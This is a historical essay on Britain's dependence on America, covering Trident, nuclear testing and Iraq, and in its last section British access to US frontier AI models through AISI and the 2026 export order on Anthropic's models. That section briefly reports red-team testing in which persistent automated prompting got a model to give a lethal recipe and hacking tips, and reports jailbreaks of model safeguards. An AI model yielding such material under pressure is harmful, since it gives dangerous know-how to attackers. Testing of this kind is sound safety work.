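Reagan and Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in 1985, met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Officials had planned the meeting as preparation for a later summit, but the two men came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear forces in five years and to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles in the next five. They also discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. Thatcher had doubts about SDI, but she would have found such an agreement even harder to accept. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to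 confine SDI research to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

Reagan had not consulted his allies about any of this. Thatcher was horrified, according to Policy Exchange's *Resolution Tempered With Restraint*, a history of British plans for a new air-launched nuclear weapon that draws on official files. Shultz then gave Britain the same briefing in Brussels as allies that had no nuclear weapons. Baroness Young, a Foreign Office minister, told the Lords that he had briefed the British "in common with our other NATO allies" (Hansard, 1986).

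Yet Britain had far more at stake than most of them, because Trident is a ballistic missile. Even if a treaty between the superpowers did not cover British forces, Britain could hardly expect the Americans to keep making and servicing a weapon they were scrapping themselves. Hansard (1986) records that in December an MP asked Sir Geoffrey Howe, the foreign secretary, whether Washington would really supply Trident "at the very moment that it was abolishing all its own ballistic missiles". *Page 133 from FCO 82-1724* (2023) summarises a secret Foreign Office message of 20 October, which recorded that Howe already shared his officials' anxieties. The message's writer wondered whether Britain had to show more loyalty to American dreams of SDI than the Americans showed to the actual British deterrent.

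Thatcher arranged to see Reagan at Camp David on 15 November. Powell's speaking notes, in *Camp David* (1986), began by praising Reagan's refusal to bargain SDI away and agreed that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles was now the priority. He attached a draft of the press statement Britain hoped for.

She had been blunter with an American who reported their conversation to Reagan on 14 November, in a note the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1986) has published. She accepted much of what Reagan had discussed at Reykjavik, including the 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons, but she could not accept "the second five years", when ballistic missiles would be abolished. She said that abolishing them would undermine the case for Trident, bring Labour to power and "cause you to lose me and the British nation".

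Thatcher and Reagan agreed a statement that gave priority to a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons over five years, and a ban on chemical weapons. The Times noted that it conspicuously left out the proposal to abolish ballistic missiles. Reagan also confirmed his full support for supplying Trident, according to a defence minister in Hansard (1986).

Reagan had not renounced abolition, though, and the idea already faced obstacles before Thatcher arrived. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told Reagan in late October that eliminating ballistic missiles within ten years would put American security at high risk. Gorbachev still insisted on limits to SDI that Reagan would not accept. *Thatcher to Reagan*, a Los Angeles Times commentary published before the visit, gave abolition little chance because neither superpower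 was likely to trust the other to comply.

Thatcher most likely joined a side that was already winning. She added a public statement of Reagan's priorities that left out abolition, and his American critics could quote it. This influenced how he presented his policy, and perhaps how long the proposal survived. She had less success with intermediate-range missiles, where both superpowers wanted an agreement. Powell admitted in his notes that Britain would have preferred to keep some of the American missiles in Europe, but the treaty of December 1987 removed them all.

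The nuclear link was clearly part of Thatcher's case this time, as it had been in Macmillan's at Nassau. Both warned a friendly president that he might soon have to deal with Labour instead, and both came away with a firm promise of missiles but a much vaguer understanding about everything else.

### The memorandum of September 1987

George Younger, the defence secretary, noted in 1987 that Britain was becoming more dependent on the United States for certain "non-operational" parts of its nuclear programme. He wanted to know what obliged the Americans to keep helping, and how easily they could stop. An air commodore on the staff of the chief of the defence staff replied that September in *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (1987).

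Either government could end the Mutual Defence Agreement with a year's notice. The officer thought the American obligations to supply missiles were as binding as Britain could reasonably expect, but he could not guarantee that they would hold if a future administration decided that the arrangement harmed American interests or that Britain was contributing too little. The exchange of warhead information depended heavily on "a US assessment of UK capability". When Britain stopped testing between 1963 and 1971, he wrote, the Americans withdrew their help on everything except basic technology. They restored it after Britain showed that it could complete the upgraded Polaris warhead on its own and tested more advanced designs. This work had given Britain "the key to unlock" the nuclear side of Trident.

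His dates are slightly off, since Britain tested in Nevada in 1964 and 1965 and then not again until 1974. But the United States decided in 1965 to narrow the exchanges, which fits his argument fairly well.

He also considered what Britain could withhold in return. The Americans had never depended significantly on British nuclear help. They had recently borrowed some tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, but only a tiny fraction of what they needed. British technical advice had been helpful over the years, yet "no single issue could have been used as a bargaining counter". An officer writing privately to his own minister could name nothing that Britain might cut off, which counts against calling the nuclear relationship interdependent. But he was considering only nuclear matters, and the Libya raid the year before had shown that the Americans still needed British airfields.

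### The French alternative

After Reykjavik, France offered Britain a way to reduce its dependence. British ministers wanted a new missile for the Tornado aircraft to replace the WE-177, an ageing free-fall nuclear bomb. In April 1987 Jacques Chirac, the French prime minister, suggested to Thatcher that she buy the missile that the French air force already used. According to Policy Exchange, British officials dropped the idea the next year because they doubted the missile's range and accuracy, and exchanging warhead information with France would be complicated. They kept talking to the French about a later model as an "insurance policy" in case something went wrong in Washington.

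In 1990 the French also offered a warhead design. British officials saw advantages in a closer nuclear relationship with France, but they concluded that working on a warhead together "would carry unacceptable risk to our vital relationship with the US". The Americans do not appear to have threatened anything. As with the French submarine parts in 1962, British officials limited their own dealings with France to protect cooperation with the United States. Dependence on the United States narrowed Britain's options but may not have changed the outcome, because officials had other reasons for caution. The French missile would probably arrive years late and cost an estimated £847 million, against £527 million for the American one they preferred.

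In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush cancelled a third missile, the cheapest of the American options, as part of wide cuts to the nuclear arsenal. Britain had been basing its new warhead on the one the Americans were developing for that missile. British officials feared that designing their own would take at least four more years and cost several hundred million pounds more. The cancellation resembled that of Skybolt, but it mattered less because Britain had Trident on the way.

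### What Britain planned to test in Nevada

The officer's argument in 1987 also explains why British ministers were so anxious to keep testing. They needed tests to develop warheads, and working warheads to convince the Americans that Britain was still worth helping. By the end of 1991 Britain had exploded 24 devices in Nevada.

The last of these, code-named Bristol, tested a new warhead for the Tornado missile. Policy Exchange found that Britain planned one more test of the same design and then three others, in 1995, 1996 and 1997, to certify the finished weapon.

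Workers had nearly finished preparing the next test, Icecap, when the Americans stopped testing. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in the American debate, describes the site in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). Workers had drilled a hole eight feet wide and 1,600 feet deep and hung a rack of instruments in a tower above it. They planned to cool a British missile warhead with dry ice before exploding it, to find out whether the cold of space would affect it. openDemocracy's *From banning nuclear tests to banning nuclear weapons* places the device in the shaft by October 1992. Von Hippel's version is more convincing, because the rack is still hanging in the tower, where tourists can see it.

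Pressure to end testing had been building since Gorbachev declared a Soviet moratorium in 1985. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, and France suspended testing in April 1992. Members of Congress from both parties then attached a moratorium to an energy spending bill, and Bush signed it very reluctantly that October.

The law stopped all American tests for nine months. After that, the president could hold up to 15 more, for limited purposes. All testing would then stop at the end of September 1996, unless another country tested after that date. Graham (2021), in *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium*, writes that the law allowed five tests a year for three years, one of which could be British. Congress counted British tests as part of the American quota, and Pringle, in *Time runs out as Clinton dithers over nuclear test*, writes that even these had to serve American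 interests.

British ministers spoke carefully in public. Jonathan Aitken, a defence minister, told the Commons in June 1992 that Britain still needed a minimum programme of tests to keep its weapons safe and effective, but added that American policy was "a matter for the United States Administration" (Hansard, 1992). In October, when the law was in force, he pointed out that it provided for Britain to keep using the Nevada site until 1996 (Hansard, 1992).

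### How Britain lobbied Clinton and lost

President Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 and had to decide by July whether to resume testing. John Major, who had succeeded Thatcher in 1990, was due in Washington in late February. In a briefing paper released by the Clinton Library (1993), the State Department described Britain as "our most reliable ally" and told Clinton that nuclear status was vital to Britain's standing in the world. The department expected Major to ask Clinton to promise to consult Britain before making any decision on nuclear testing or missile defence.

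The British had strong allies inside the administration. The weapons laboratories asked for all 15 tests, three of them British. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, surprised her staff by refusing to approve them until she had heard outside advice, and called a meeting that spring. James Schlesinger, who as defence secretary had kept British officials waiting for an answer on Polaris in 1973, now argued that Britain should be able to test. If it did, he thought the Americans "might as well be hung for a sheep as a lamb" and test too.

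Von Hippel and another outside expert doubted that the tests were technically necessary. The law allowed a safety test only to add a specific safety feature to an existing warhead, and the navy had rejected the only such feature the laboratories proposed. The laboratories also did not seem particularly worried about the reliability of any weapon. Von Hippel recalled that one laboratory director then suggested to O'Leary that the laboratories could do without tests if she kept up their funding.

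O'Leary advised Clinton against testing, but the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. For a while Clinton leaned towards a smaller programme of nine tests, including the three British ones, according to The Independent's *Clinton to extend ban on nuclear testing*. But 36 senators and 100 members of the House publicly called on him to extend the moratorium, and he worried that testing would weaken his campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons. On 3 July he extended the moratorium to September 1994, provided no other country tested first.

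Major's government had lobbied intensely in private, with plenty of chances to make its case and with the Pentagon and the State Department on its side. Under Risse-Kappen's theory, an ally in that position should have done well. But coalitions with officials were of limited use when Congress applied the decisive pressure and the president himself wanted a test ban. The Independent reported that British officials could see how the decision was going and had already begun to play down the importance of testing.

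China tested in October 1993, which allowed Clinton to resume testing under the condition he had set, but he did not. When he extended the moratorium again in 1994, Britain had little choice but to follow, and the Foreign Office said, according to The Independent, that it had "no intention of testing while the US moratorium continues".

France had its own test site in the Pacific and could test despite Washington's opposition. It carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996, while the American moratorium was still in force. Britain could not do the same. British ministers wanted to test and said so, but they stopped because the Americans had stopped. This is the clearest case of subordination in the nuclear relationship, and it did not require Washington to threaten Britain or even to want to restrain it.

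Losing the tests probably mattered less to Britain than its lobbying suggested. In March 1993, four months before Clinton's decision, the defence secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, had told his officials to propose abandoning the new Tornado missile because Britain could not afford it. Most of the planned tests were for that missile's warhead. Rifkind announced the cancellation in October and decided that Trident would also cover smaller nuclear strikes. He had warned Major that relying on one system would leave Britain without a fallback if anything went wrong. After the WE-177 bomb left service in 1998, every British nuclear weapon depended on an American missile.

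Britain also kept its access to American warhead information after testing ended, although the officer's reasoning in 1987 might have led ministers to fear losing it. The Americans had stopped testing as well, so they could no longer judge British scientists by their test results. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation*, a commentary on his memorandum, explains that political trust now sustains the exchanges more than technical achievement does.

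### Britain ratifies and the Senate refuses

Negotiators in Geneva finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and Britain and the United States both signed it on 24 September. Britain ratified it in April 1998, on the same day as France. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, when it won less than half the votes and needed two-thirds. According to von Hippel, opponents doubted that anyone could verify the treaty, that it would stop other countries from getting the bomb, and that American warheads would stay reliable without tests.

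Britain ratified the treaty without waiting for the Senate and stayed in it afterwards, which is evidence of some autonomy. By ratifying, ministers promised not to test even if a later president reopened Nevada to them. But they were following Clinton, who had made the treaty a high priority and was at the time trying to get it through the Senate himself. They also gave up little while Nevada stayed closed.

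## 1997–2026: Iraq and the argument over dependence

Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister whose government ratified the test ban in 1998, later committed far more to gaining influence in Washington. In March 2003 he sent three combat brigades to join the American invasion of Iraq. He believed that an ally who gave full support could influence President George W. Bush's decisions from the inside. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), an official investigation led by the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, spent seven years examining how Britain went to war and what happened afterwards. It published Blair's private notes to Bush, which let historians compare Blair's requests with the results much sooner after the events than they could for Macmillan.

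### What Blair asked for

Bush decided at the end of 2001 to seek regime change in Iraq. Britain still favoured containing Saddam Hussein with sanctions and weapons inspections, and its lawyers advised that war for regime change would be unlawful. At Bush's ranch in Crawford, Texas, in April 2002, Blair proposed that the allies reconcile the two policies by giving Saddam an ultimatum to readmit United Nations inspectors or face the consequences. Blair also wanted Bush to act with international support, to push for peace between Israel and the Palestinians, and to have a convincing plan for Iraq after Saddam.

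Senior ministers and officials in London took these points as conditions for British participation, but Blair did not present them to Bush that way. He began a note to the president on 28 July "I will be with you, whatever", and then set out the difficulties. Only his own staff saw the note before he sent it. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, got a copy afterwards, but the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, did not.

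Bush decided on 7 September to take Iraq back to the United Nations, and the Inquiry concluded that Blair "undoubtedly influenced" him. British diplomats then helped to narrow the American draft of resolution 1441 from a wider list of complaints to disarmament, and the Security Council passed it in November. This counts as influence by the standards used for earlier episodes, because Britain wanted something that much of the administration did not, American policy moved towards it, and the records connect that move to Britain.

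Blair's leverage was British participation in the war. His foreign policy adviser, Sir David Manning, had told Bush that Britain could not possibly take part unless the United States went through the UN. Despite Blair's note, the Americans understood that they might lose an ally they badly wanted if they refused. Going through the UN was also the most important of Blair's requests that they granted.

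Blair had much less success on timing. In January 2003 he asked Bush to give the inspectors until the end of March or early April. On 31 January he learned that the campaign could begin around 10 March, and he told Bush that he was "solidly with the President". Bush agreed to seek a second UN resolution to help him, despite major reservations in the administration. Britain, the United States and Spain introduced a draft on 24 February but gave up in March after failing to win enough support. Bush would not delay the war to give the effort more time to succeed.

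Blair hardly tested his influence over the occupation. He understood how much the period after the invasion would matter but "did not press President Bush for definite assurances" about American plans, according to the passage quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *British inquiry catalogs Blair's Iraq war lapses*. After the invasion, Britain had only limited influence on American decisions in Iraq.

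Chilcot concluded that Blair "overestimated his ability to influence US decisions on Iraq", the Church Times reported. William Inboden, a historian who worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, objected in a roundtable published by ISSF that the Inquiry had treated influence too much as a transaction. He has a point, since a list of requests granted and refused can miss the effect of two years of regular conversation. But a broader idea of influence does not change the fact that Blair asked for more time and did not get it.

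### The penalties of refusing

The Inquiry gave two main reasons why Blair's government deferred to Washington. The government believed Britain could best influence American policy by committing its full support. It also feared that "vital areas of co-operation" would suffer if Britain held back, and this second reason is the one that matters for the charge of subordination.

Sir Kevin Tebbit, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, was among those who worried about this. In July 2002 he had advised Hoon that Britain should engage seriously with American planning in order to influence it. In a minute quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, he recognised the risk of "converting an unviable plan into a credible one". He told a private hearing of the inquiry in 2010 that British officers would lose influence over the planning if they stayed out of it. But if they joined in, he said, the Americans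 might assume that Britain was coming, whether or not Bush had met its political conditions.

By Christmas 2002 Tebbit thought the penalties for breaking with the Americans would be "very severe", even if those conditions were not fully met. On 14 January 2003 he sent Hoon a private minute, "Iraq: What If?", on how Washington would react if Britain refused to join a war without a second resolution. Three days later Blair agreed to deploy the three brigades, without a collective discussion among senior ministers.

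Chilcot and his colleagues doubted that the penalties would have been so bad. They thought direct opposition would have done serious short-term damage, but that holding to Britain's own conditions would not have fundamentally changed the relationship. Britain had differed with Washington over Suez, Vietnam and Grenada, and close cooperation had survived. France and Germany openly opposed the Iraq war, apparently without lasting harm to their relations with the United States. Chilcot's judgement is reasonable, though Blair had to decide without knowing how Bush would treat the French.

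Even if Blair's fear was exaggerated, it could still have made him defer. But he also had his own reasons for supporting the war. In the July note he called getting rid of Saddam "the right thing to do", while admitting that Saddam could be contained. He wrote that eight months before the invasion, so it is better evidence of his views than the similar passages in his memoirs. So it is hard to show that he would have rejected the war if he had felt free to. The case for subordination is stronger on the timetable, because he plainly wanted a different one and gave it up.

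Washington did not insist on the size of the British force either. The Americans wanted British bases, special forces and some other capabilities, and to avoid seeming to act alone. The Iraq Inquiry found that any contribution beyond that was "largely discretionary", and that the main pressure to make it as large as possible came from Britain's own armed forces. American commanders asked for a British division in southern Iraq once it looked as though Turkey might block the northern route, but by then British officers had been planning a large ground force for months.

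### Was Trident one of the "vital areas"?

In its summary of the relationship with Washington, the Iraq Inquiry lists defence and intelligence as areas of close cooperation. It does not mention the supply of missiles or the exchange of warhead designs. It therefore makes no finding on whether ministers joined the war to protect Britain's nuclear force.

Tebbit's evidence is not much more help. When Sir Lawrence Freedman, a member of the Inquiry, asked what the penalties would have been, Tebbit said it would have been awkward to leave a joint venture at such a late stage. According to the Iraq Inquiry, his minute of 14 January dealt only with possible damage to the "strategic relationship" because that was what Hoon had asked about. The phrase could easily include Trident, but it could just as well mean intelligence, military planning and the trust between the two governments.

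The defence writer Chris Bellamy called the British deterrent "probably the least independent of any" and wondered, reasonably, whether this was one reason why Blair had taken such pains to support American policy.

The silence about nuclear supplies has two different possible explanations, and either would have left much the same written record. One is that everyone at the top of the Ministry of Defence knew where the missiles came from, so an official who warned of damage to the relationship did not need to mention them. He would also have had good reason not to write down that Britain might go to war to keep its missiles. The other is that nobody mentioned Trident because nobody imagined that Bush would interfere with it.

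There is a small reason to prefer the second. In 1962 and 1990, British officials wrote that working with France on nuclear matters might endanger cooperation with the United States, so they were willing to put such fears on paper. But those decisions were about nuclear technology, where the connection was obvious. A 2002 memorandum on what refusing to fight would mean for Trident would be stronger evidence than anything inferred from the lack of such a record, even if officials concluded in it that the missiles were safe.

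### What the Defence Committee asked in 2006

In 2006, when the government was preparing to replace the Trident submarines, the House of Commons Defence Committee said Britain had to decide "what level of dependence upon the United States" it would accept in a new system (quoted in Plesch, 2008, *A state in denial*). The committee wanted the public debate to cover the diplomatic as well as the operational effects of dependence, and to compare Britain's idea of independence with France's.

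People who wanted Britain to keep the bomb conceded much of the technical case that it depended on the United States. The strategist Colin Gray told the committee that the force was "a hostage to American goodwill" and would remain one. Julian Lewis, a pro-nuclear MP, thought that without American support Britain's ability to continue would be "very slim to the point of invisibility". They disagreed with critics such as Plesch mainly about whether this dependence mattered.

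Plesch shows that dependence goes well beyond the missiles. He says the British warhead is based on an American design, the W-76. The guidance and firing systems are American. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the US energy department to make additional weapon parts for Britain as necessary. When Plesch wrote, the American company Lockheed Martin had a one-third share in managing Aldermaston, and Halliburton, also American, owned 51 per cent of the firm that maintained the submarines. He thinks Britain no longer has the industry to replace all this, almost however much it spent.

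He also argues that Britain agrees with Washington in return for this support. An old secret British assessment, "The Dangers of Becoming an American Satellite", expected the United States to "exact a price", and warned that the more Britain relied on American support, the more it would suffer if the Americans withheld it. Sir Frank Cooper, formerly the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, said that the Americans had undue influence over British defence policy. Clive Ponting, another former official there, said that "when the chips are down we side with the Americans" because Britain valued their nuclear and intelligence material so highly.

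Ponting's remark is the most direct testimony from inside the British government that Britain was subordinate. But he was a harsh critic of official policy who had left the ministry after a trial for leaking papers about the Falklands War, at which the jury acquitted him. He also named nuclear and intelligence material together, so it is hard to know whether either alone would have been enough to make Britain subordinate. Plesch's main example, Thatcher's support for Reagan's missile defence programme, is weak evidence because she had her own reasons for backing the research.

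### Firing the missiles and keeping them

Defenders of the arrangement usually answer, as an opinion article in the UK Defence Journal does, that Britain can fire its missiles without American permission. That is true, but the Defence Committee had also asked about diplomacy. A prime minister who is free to fire the missiles in a war may still hesitate in peacetime to annoy the country that services them.

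A better reply is that a cut-off would work slowly. A former official who had helped to buy Trident told Plesch that the Royal Navy in the 1980s expected the system to keep working for eighteen months without American support. Plesch suspects that the period has since shortened, because American companies have taken on more of the work. The estimate is second-hand and old, but if it is roughly right, it weakens the simplest version of the subordination argument, because a president who wanted British troops for a war two months away could not use a cut-off to disarm Britain before the war began.

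Eighteen months is also far too short for Britain to design and build its own missile, so even a slow threat can affect policy. It does little to help Washington win a particular argument, but it gives every British government a reason to avoid a lasting breach. Prime ministers facing such a threat would refuse some requests, as Wilson did over Vietnam, without questioning the alliance itself. Prime ministers who simply valued the alliance would be expected to do the same.

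Plesch points out that a realist like Gray, who held that states act from interest, should not have expected "goodwill" to keep the missiles coming. The obvious reason for the United States to keep supplying them is that it gets something in return. Kahan argues in an undergraduate thesis, *The US-UK Nuclear Relationship* (2017), that the American base on Diego Garcia is worth significantly more to Washington than any money it saves through the nuclear partnership. If so, cutting off Trident would risk something the Americans want to keep. Kahan also thinks the United States might gain if Britain gave up Trident and spent the money on conventional forces, which suggests that the Americans do not need a British bomb for its own sake.

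Most British MPs were willing to accept the dependence. In July 2016, less than two weeks after Chilcot published his findings on Blair and Bush, the Commons voted by 472 to 117 to renew the Trident force with new submarines, which will carry the same American missiles.

### An agreement without an end date

The two governments used to renew the Mutual Defence Agreement periodically, as they did in 2004, but in 2024 they amended it to last indefinitely. This made British access more secure by removing a regular opportunity for a president or Congress to hold up the exchanges to get something from London. It also showed that neither government was planning for Britain to manage alone.

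The amendment reduced dependence less than it might appear, because it did not cover the sale of missiles. It also could not remove the air commodore's 1987 worry that a future administration might turn against the arrangement. An indefinite treaty allows such an administration to keep helping, but can't make it help generously or promptly.

That worry returned to British debate in 2025 and 2026, during President Donald Trump's second term. It largely repeated Gray's point, but with less confidence in American goodwill. Working relations between officials can hold up better than relations between leaders, as they did in 1973, when American agencies reportedly ignored much of Kissinger's intelligence cut-off. Sir David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, told a UK parliamentary committee that intelligence sharing with the United States was "as good as it ever was",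 and described it as cooperation between professionals facing common threats. But the two countries exchange intelligence every day, whereas Britain has much less to offer in return for missiles.

In the dispute over American use of British bases in the Iran war, Britain could withhold access at once. Ministers' public statements about Trident are poor evidence of whether they feared losing American support, because they would be unlikely to mention it either way. Britain's actions and Washington's response are more informative. If ministers had privately opposed an American operation but opened the airfields because they feared losing support for Trident, that would be subordination. If they refused and American support continued unchanged, it would look more like Heath's refusals in October 1973, which did not end American help with Polaris.

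## 2023–2026: British access to American frontier AI models

Britain's access to American AI models comes from the companies that build them, not from a treaty. In November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their new models. Sunak's government set up the institute now called AISI to do the testing. In August 2026 Paul Sandle of Reuters reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were still giving the institute models before release under voluntary agreements.

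Britain's access to AI models was a looser arrangement than the nuclear partnership, and at first it left Britain less exposed to American politics. Sharing warhead designs had required an act of Congress, but Anthropic could give British civil servants access to a model without US government approval.

In April 2024 the British and American governments also signed a memorandum under which AISI and a new American institute would develop tests together. It gave Britain no right to receive any company's model. That November AISI published the results of the two institutes' joint pre-release test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. President Trump's administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, a few months after Britain had renamed its own. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International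 Governance of AI Safety* (2025), both institutes now deal only with security risks.

### What AISI's testers receive

AISI's testers get access to models before the public does and try to make them do things their developers have forbidden. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which they asked an AI system how to make a lethal mixture. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers share such findings with the developer, and the institute informs British and allied governments about new capabilities and risks.

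Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their frontier models on servers in the United States, and foreign users reach them over the internet (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). These users do not normally get a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the company closes the connection, their testing stops that day, whereas cutting off support for Trident would take much longer to have any effect.

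AISI also cannot stop a release. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The question came up again in the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, when a peer complained that Anthropic had released two models even though AISI had found ways around their safeguards before launch. In the transcript published as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister praised AISI's relations with developers but offered it no new powers.

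### Mythos Preview

The arrangement worked well for Britain in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them repair their systems first. AISI also received the model and, according to The Star, was the only government body outside the United States to get it for testing.

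About a week after Anthropic's announcement, British ministers used the results in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which told companies that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than earlier models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and that Mythos completed all of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. Without early access, British officials would have had to rely on Anthropic's own description of a model that few people in Britain could use.

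Washington was also becoming more interested in testing. In May the American institute announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. The agreements probably made AISI less valuable to the Americans, who would now have more test results of their own.

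### The order of 12 June

Early in June Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for selected users. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some of its safeguards removed, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. AISI had tested both before release.

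At 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic published its account the same day, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later discussed the controls in public, so this part of the story does not depend on anonymous sources alone.

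American export law lets the Commerce Department tell one company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, without first making a rule for the whole industry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies Lutnick's order as one of these "is informed" letters. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world. Export law was designed mainly for goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but it also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if nothing leaves the country. The order therefore also covered foreigners living in the United States.

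Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which Washington had used export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic's weights had not moved, so Lutnick was treating a model as exported when someone used it from abroad. Reddie notes that lawyers can still dispute whether existing law allows this. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) that they understood he had relied on a regulation about military intelligence. They asked what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, and whether he had skipped the public notice that the law requires for newly controlled technologies.

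The immediate cause was a warning from Amazon. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive told officials. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that AISI, the US government and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic could therefore cite British testing in its defence, but that testing had not stopped Lutnick from acting.

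### Why Anthropic shut the models down for everyone

Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. The order had not required this, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But it applied to every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, and researchers at the University of Surrey explain that the company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice. Checking passports at login would not have been enough, because many businesses had built the models into their own software, where a foreign employee could use one without an Anthropic account. Reddie thinks the general shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is plausible, since it gave American customers a reason to complain to Lutnick, but the difficulty of complying is enough to explain the shutdown.

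The American limits on Mythos 5 were not aimed at Britain. Parts of the US National Security Agency lost access too, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that American officials had also worried about a Mythos user with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. As with Skybolt in 1962 and nuclear testing in 1992, an American decision made for other reasons took away something Britain relied on.

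British ministers seem to have sought an exception. Miller (2026), in *Keir Starmer's Push for UK Access to Advanced AI Models*, writes that Starmer, then prime minister, asked for one and that American officials firmly refused. The account is brief and appears on an investment website, so it is weak evidence. The government said much less in the Lords debate of 16 June, when the minister told peers that Britain was in touch with Washington but that it was not for her to discuss American export decisions.

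Several peers wanted Britain to have its own frontier model. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, said that one could be trained for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. The minister preferred to spend £1.6 billion on British AI firms and hardware, with the aim of "building leverage" by making technologies that other countries could not do without. The minister came close to admitting that Britain did not yet have much leverage over AI, just as it had little over nuclear supplies in 1987.

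### Who got the models back, and when

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. According to Semafor, his letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees. A British engineer at one of those institutions could therefore use the model again, but a British bank or government department could not. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations and was still working with the US government on access for its international partners.

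There is no sign that Britain affected the timing. The reasons Lutnick gave, in public and in his letters, concerned Anthropic. He wrote on X that his department had spent two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised, he said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. The company had also promised to work with the government on future releases. If Starmer did ask for special treatment, he did not get it, since Britain regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else.

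The order had a more lasting effect on the companies. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, the Commerce Department could still withdraw access whenever it chose. After June, an AI company that wanted to show a new model to a foreign government had to consider how Lutnick might react, even without an order from him.

The White House also began making informal requests. On 25 June Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, from one anonymous source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI initially did so. In August the administration met AI companies to settle a review process for closed models, which their developers keep under tight control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) said it was unclear whether the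 White House would ever publish the details. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a report, based on two anonymous sources, that the government had begun choosing which organisations could use the most powerful models. The White House called the scheme voluntary.

### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations but not to AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anonymous British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a related British fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

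OpenAI had meanwhile let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, before public release. The Cabinet Office emphasised this when journalists asked about Anthropic. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also mentioned it in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access" to Mythos 5.1. So Anthropic had stopped treating AISI as an exception, but it had not singled out Britain.

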